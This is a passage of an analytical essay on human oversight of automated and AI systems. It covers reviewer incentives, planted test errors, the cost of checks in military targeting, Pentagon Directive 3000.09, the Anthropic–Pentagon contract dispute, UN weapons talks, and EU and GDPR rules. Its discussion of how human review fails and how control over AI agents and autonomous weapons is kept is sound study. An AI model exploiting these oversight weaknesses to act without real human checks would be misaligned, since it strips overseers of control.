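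Spreading responsibility also creates a risk that each person will leave oversight to someone else. The researchers found this risk when they applied their template to hiring, where two people were formally responsible for overseeing the same system. They tested whether organisations could use the framework, but did not test whether it reduced harm.

Formal authority to override the machine is not enough if staff are penalized for using it, as naviHealth's reportedly were. Incentives can also improve review. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who stood to gain money from correct answers became more willing to override an AI's advice, and their accuracy improved. An employer can't pay for correct answers in ordinary cases when nobody knows what they are, but it can in planted cases, where the answers are known. It then no longer has to judge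 reviewers by their speed or by how often they agree with the machine.

An organisation could protect reviewers' right to refuse by halting the action after a refusal until someone other than the reviewer's line manager has looked at it, and by not penalising honest mistakes. The software could also ask for a short reason for both approvals and refusals, so that approving is no longer easier. Some refusals will be wrong, and the organisation has to accept the delay they cause.

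### When checking costs too much

All of these measures take time, and critics can fairly object that the machine was supposed to save time. A company that checks everything may lose customers to one that doesn't, and in combat a delay can get people killed.

A military check is worth the delay if it saves more lives than are lost by waiting. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of proposed targets are wrong, that a strike on a wrong target kills 20 civilians on average, and that a ten-minute check catches 60% of the wrong ones. The check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × 20 = 0.24 lives per target. If the target is a rocket launcher with a 5% chance of firing within those ten minutes and killing four people, the delay causes 0.2 expected deaths, so the check is just worthwhile. If the chance of firing is 10%, the delay causes 0.4 expected deaths and the army should skip the check.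 Counting launchers that the reviewer wrongly spares, which this calculation omits, would strengthen the case for skipping it.

The delay does almost no harm when the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow. The objection is therefore weak for fixed targets like the site in Minab, which had been on file for years, but strong for air defence. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide can't consult a second reviewer, but its commanders can check earlier by restricting automatic fire where friendly aircraft fly and by drilling crews on aircraft that look like missiles.

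A common way to keep human review effective is to concentrate checks where an error would be grave and irreversible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives costly or irreversible mistakes as the main reason for overseeing agents. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible. At that rate, a person checking only those actions would review eight out of 1,000, which would take 16 minutes at two minutes each, compared with more than 33 hours for all 1,000. An organisation that uses confidence routing, which selects cases by how likely an error is, can add a rule that grave actions always go to a person, whatever the machine's confidence score.

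The amount of checking also depends on how well the machine's doubtful cases stand out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed a large difference in staff costs.

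Concentrating human checks on serious or irreversible actions works only if someone sorts the actions correctly, and sorting mistakes can be hard to see. Refusing an insurance claim looks reversible because the insurer can pay later, but a patient who goes without treatment while waiting may not recover. Small errors can also add up to a serious one, as when an agent makes a thousand harmless-looking changes to a database. It therefore helps to plant some of the test errors among the actions that the organisation has decided not to check, to find out whether anyone would notice.

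## What laws and military policies require of the human

Planted errors, second reviewers and limits on the pace of work are voluntary almost everywhere. Many laws and military policies require a human, but most specify only that a person must take part or what that person must be able to do. They rarely specify how many of the machine's errors the person must catch.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and it binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has taken an active part in US drone strikes, or to police and border forces.

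Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, choose when to fire and guide itself to the target, as long as the operator still decides what to attack.

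These definitions fit the do-nothing test fairly well, because a weapon that fires unless someone vetoes the shot counts as autonomous. The table applies the definitions to four simplified examples.

| Example | Class under the directive | Must senior officials approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a truck an operator has marked, even after the link fails | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Air-defence battery that fires at incoming missiles unless its crew objects | Autonomous, with a supervising operator | No, if it protects an occupied base or vehicle from sudden attack |
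| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | Autonomous | Yes, before development and again before use |
| Software that ranks vehicles for an officer to choose from | Not a weapon system | No |

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires all the weapons in the table to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons explains that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of fighting and even functions of one weapon. According to the paper, people can exercise judgment by taking part in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without having to control it manually.

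On this reading, a person doesn't have to approve each strike. A commander might know from fresh reconnaissance that a valley contains enemy tanks and no civilians, and send in a drone that will attack any tank it finds in the next 20 minutes. The commander has exercised judgement about the place, the time and the type of target, even though nobody looked at the particular tank the drone hit. That judgement could be better informed than that of an operator who has ten seconds to approve a strike. But it depends on conditions in the valley not changing, and the phrase sets no limit on how old the commander's information may be.

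Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping the 2012 wording instead of clarifying it. Some flexibility is reasonable in a policy that covers both missile interceptors and tank-hunting drones. But without published levels of human judgment for particular kinds of weapon, an outsider can't tell whether a system complies.

The directive is more specific about preparations for battle. It requires realistic testing, training for operators, displays they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching the system on and off. A Department of Defense summary adds that people who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

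The directive's requirements mostly don't apply to decision-support software, because it excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A vehicle detector built into an attack drone has to pass the weapon's tests, but the same detector in Maven is outside the directive, even if it proposes a thousand targets a day. The law of war still applies to the people who approve those targets, but the directive doesn't guarantee them a minimum review time or the right to see the original video. The directive also would not have addressed the outdated record behind the strike in Minab.

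### The 2026 doctrine and memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what to attack, but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported that it describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. A new chapter on the future predicts a move from this augmented intelligence to autonomous operation, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

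The doctrine's chapter about the future doesn't authorise any weapons, and Directive 3000.09 already allowed autonomous ones. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The statement is compatible with the doctrine, since the official was describing current practice. It also leaves the Pentagon to decide which decisions are critical. If choosing among three targets counts as critical but narrowing 1,000 vehicles down to those three does not, software can do the narrowing alone and the statement is still true.

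On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. This is a little surprising because the Pentagon published both earlier versions, but the update may be late.

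The memorandum hints at what a revision might contain. It requires military AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop can do that, so supervision would satisfy a directive built on this definition. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the update could signal a major change in policy. The change may be smaller, given how much the present directive already permits.

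US policy on nuclear weapons sets a much firmer rule. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Guidance issued under President Biden in 2024 repeated the rule for AI. Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI and its associated guidance, presumably including the nuclear provision, but the 2022 commitment doesn't depend on that guidance.

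### Autonomous Warfare Command

Defence Secretary Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that he wanted a new military command for drones and robots, led by a four-star officer. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial capability and promised a nominee for commander by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent writes that the command needs Congress's authorisation, but according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it under existing law, and only its special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation.

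The memo gives the command the mission of building unmanned systems rapidly and cheaply and "winning the cost exchange". It is a one-page schedule and understandably does not set out what human judgement should involve. Directive 3000.09 relies heavily on testing weapons before troops receive them, and a bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. The people under pressure to deliver drones would then also judge whether operators can control them. The provision was only in the Senate's bill, so it may not become law.

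A single command could also help oversight. Each service now sees only the errors of its own drones. An office that collected errors from every service could notice a fault that looks like bad luck to any one unit.

### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic tried to set a limit on autonomous weapons through its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. It refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

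The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". After Anthropic refused, Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared it a supply-chain risk, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon argued that it can't depend on a model whose maker may stop it from doing work that the department considers lawful and necessary. Trump's June memorandum made it general policy that no company should be able, without the government's approval, to block, weaken or materially change an AI system that American forces rely on.

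Anthropic challenged two supply chain risk designations, each made under a different law, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California set one aside. The law in that case concerned sabotage by an adversary, and she found that it did not cover a company openly enforcing its contract. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

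On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as "manipulating" the product. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but the law concerned what the company did, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In her view, a supplier that openly enforces its own limits does not pose the kind of risk the law covers.

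The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery, which favours the dissent. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would discourage developers from building safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the administration opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably grant a rehearing,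 because it has overturned similar rulings before. The court does not seem to have decided by early December.

Neither court ruled on whether a weapon needs a person's approval. The contract still mattered for that question because Directive 3000.09 doesn't forbid fully autonomous weapons, so "all lawful use" can include them. The Pentagon has a fair objection to suppliers making the rules, since nobody elected them and an army that bought models from three companies might have to follow three different policies on force. But without the contractual limit, the remaining restriction is mostly a policy that the Pentagon writes for itself, though Congress could settle the matter with a law.

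### Meaningful human control

Many supporters of an international treaty want it to require "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The phrase sounds stronger than "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it needs a definition just as much. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a definition with two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

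The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the second, tracing, any outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person has to understand what the system can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

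The drone that follows a marked truck after its link fails does not meet the tracking condition. If the soldiers in the truck climb out with their hands up, the operator has a strong moral reason to call off the attack, but the drone recognises only the shape of the truck. It may still meet the tracing condition if the operator knew how it would behave without a link and chose to launch it anyway.

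Cigna's PxDx fails on tracking for a similar reason. A note in the patient's file might justify an unusual test, but nothing in the file could change the result. Tracing the decision leads to the managers who designed the process rather than the doctor who signed, because the managers understood the process better than the doctor understood the claim.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A machine nobody is watching could in principle meet both, and a system could have an approval button and still fail both. This makes the definition useful, because it focuses attention on what changes the outcome, but also hard to enforce. An inspector can measure how long a reviewer had to decide, but would struggle to establish that a missile responds to moral reasons, or to decide whose reasons count when a commander and a designer disagree.

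### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russian objections defeated the plan in an all-night session. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that the United States and Israel also opposed it.

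The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses a softer word than "negotiate" because some delegations would not accept that term, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Both descriptions are defensible, because the parties had never before agreed to draft anything of the kind, and the same states can still veto the draft in 2028.

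Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons looks smaller when governments have to commit to more. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on a fairly short timetable. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiations, according to the Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Voting for a resolution commits a government to less than accepting a deadline does, and the General Assembly also has more members than the convention.

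Opponents of new rules have long argued that the existing law of war is enough and that adding to it would be premature. Another obstacle is that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*. In a 2022 paper for the talks, for example, China described the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban based on that definition would restrict them little.

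The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. These rules would probably still let an air-defence battery fire at missiles without a person approving each shot. Maven would be largely unaffected, because people choose its targets.

Supporters could also negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as governments did for the 1997 ban on landmines and the 2008 ban on cluster bombs. This would avoid the veto, but the United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties and would probably not join this one.

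### What companies have to do

The European Union's AI Act covers the civilian side in much more detail. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

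This covers three of the four conditions of meaningful oversight rather well, but it gives no number for the fourth, time. The Act also requires developers to declare how accurate the machine is, but nobody has to declare how accurate the machine and its reviewers are together. A company could meet the wording on automation bias with just a warning, which Skitka's experiment suggests may do little.

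The strictest rule concerns software that identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Separate confirmation matters because a second reviewer who knows the first one's answer adds much less.

The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Its high-risk list includes assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance but does not mention a private insurer's handling of claims, so a system like PxDx used in Europe might fall outside Article 14.

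The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on that list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Until then, Europeans can rely on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but in the first two cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

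The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could avoid it by having an employee click to approve each decision, if a click counted as human involvement. To prevent this, European regulators' guidance requires the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling comes closer than most rules to addressing cases where a machine settles the decision before a person sees it.

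California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone raises the same difficulty, because a manager who signs a list of dismissals has technically taken part. The ban's strength therefore depends on what it requires the manager to do. An earlier bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, would have required employers who relied mainly on software for such decisions to have a person review its output and gather other relevant information. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in October 2025.

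### Whether requiring a human protects anyone

Green (2022) thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things the evidence suggests they can't, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable, and so helps governments adopt ones they should have rejected.

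American health insurance gives his argument some support, although he wrote about governments. Many states require a doctor to review such refusals, and PxDx complied with that rule, at least formally. Each refusal carried a doctor's signature that made it look like a medical judgement, and patients might have been more suspicious of a letter signed by a computer.

Still, the rule gave the patients who sued Cigna a standard to hold the company to. In the case over nH Predict, UnitedHealth's written promise that doctors would make the decisions now serves the same purpose. Without any such requirement, the insurers could have dropped even the doctor's signature, and the plaintiffs would have less to argue in court.

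Green would shift the burden of proof to government agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could then review and reject the plan. This seems right for welfare offices and courts. An army could not publish all its results, but it could test whether reviewers catch planted errors and share the results with inspectors or a congressional committee.

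A second criticism is that when an automated system fails, the nearest person may be blamed despite having had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

The crash in Tempe is partly a case of misplaced blame. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, even though investigators had criticised how the company set up her job. But Vasquez had not been watching the road, so she deserved some of the blame. A clearer case would be an analyst blamed for approving a wrong target after 17 seconds, when nominations arrived too fast to allow more time.

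Witnesses warned Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments on automation bias support this warning. A record of approval shows that somebody pressed a button, but not what they looked at or whether they would have refused a bad target.

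Defenders of these requirements can reply that naming a person keeps someone responsible, even if that person catches few errors. Governments at the UN talks agreed in 2019 that accountability can't be transferred to machines, and the Pentagon's new doctrine makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area. This is a good reason to name someone, but the operator is a poor candidate because operators usually choose neither the software nor the pace of the work. A rule that held the commander responsible for both would answer much of Elish's criticism, because the commander can slow the work down or add reviewers.

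Another objection is to the requirements themselves. If a machine makes fewer fatal mistakes alone than with a human reviewer, a law requiring the reviewer will cause more deaths. The United States has argued at the UN talks that autonomy can reduce civilian deaths by making weapons more precise. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that future robots could obey the law of war better than soldiers do, since they wouldn't need to fire to protect themselves and wouldn't feel fear or anger. The crew of the Vincennes, under stress, shot down an airliner even though their system had the correct data.

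That argument is serious, but armies rarely have the figures it needs. In 2003 the Patriot system misidentified the British Tornado, and holding fire would probably have saved the airmen. To find out which kind of case is more common, an army would have to establish what each target really was, including those it destroyed. It often has no investigators on the ground, and it may record a burnt-out truck as an enemy vehicle because somebody decided to attack it.
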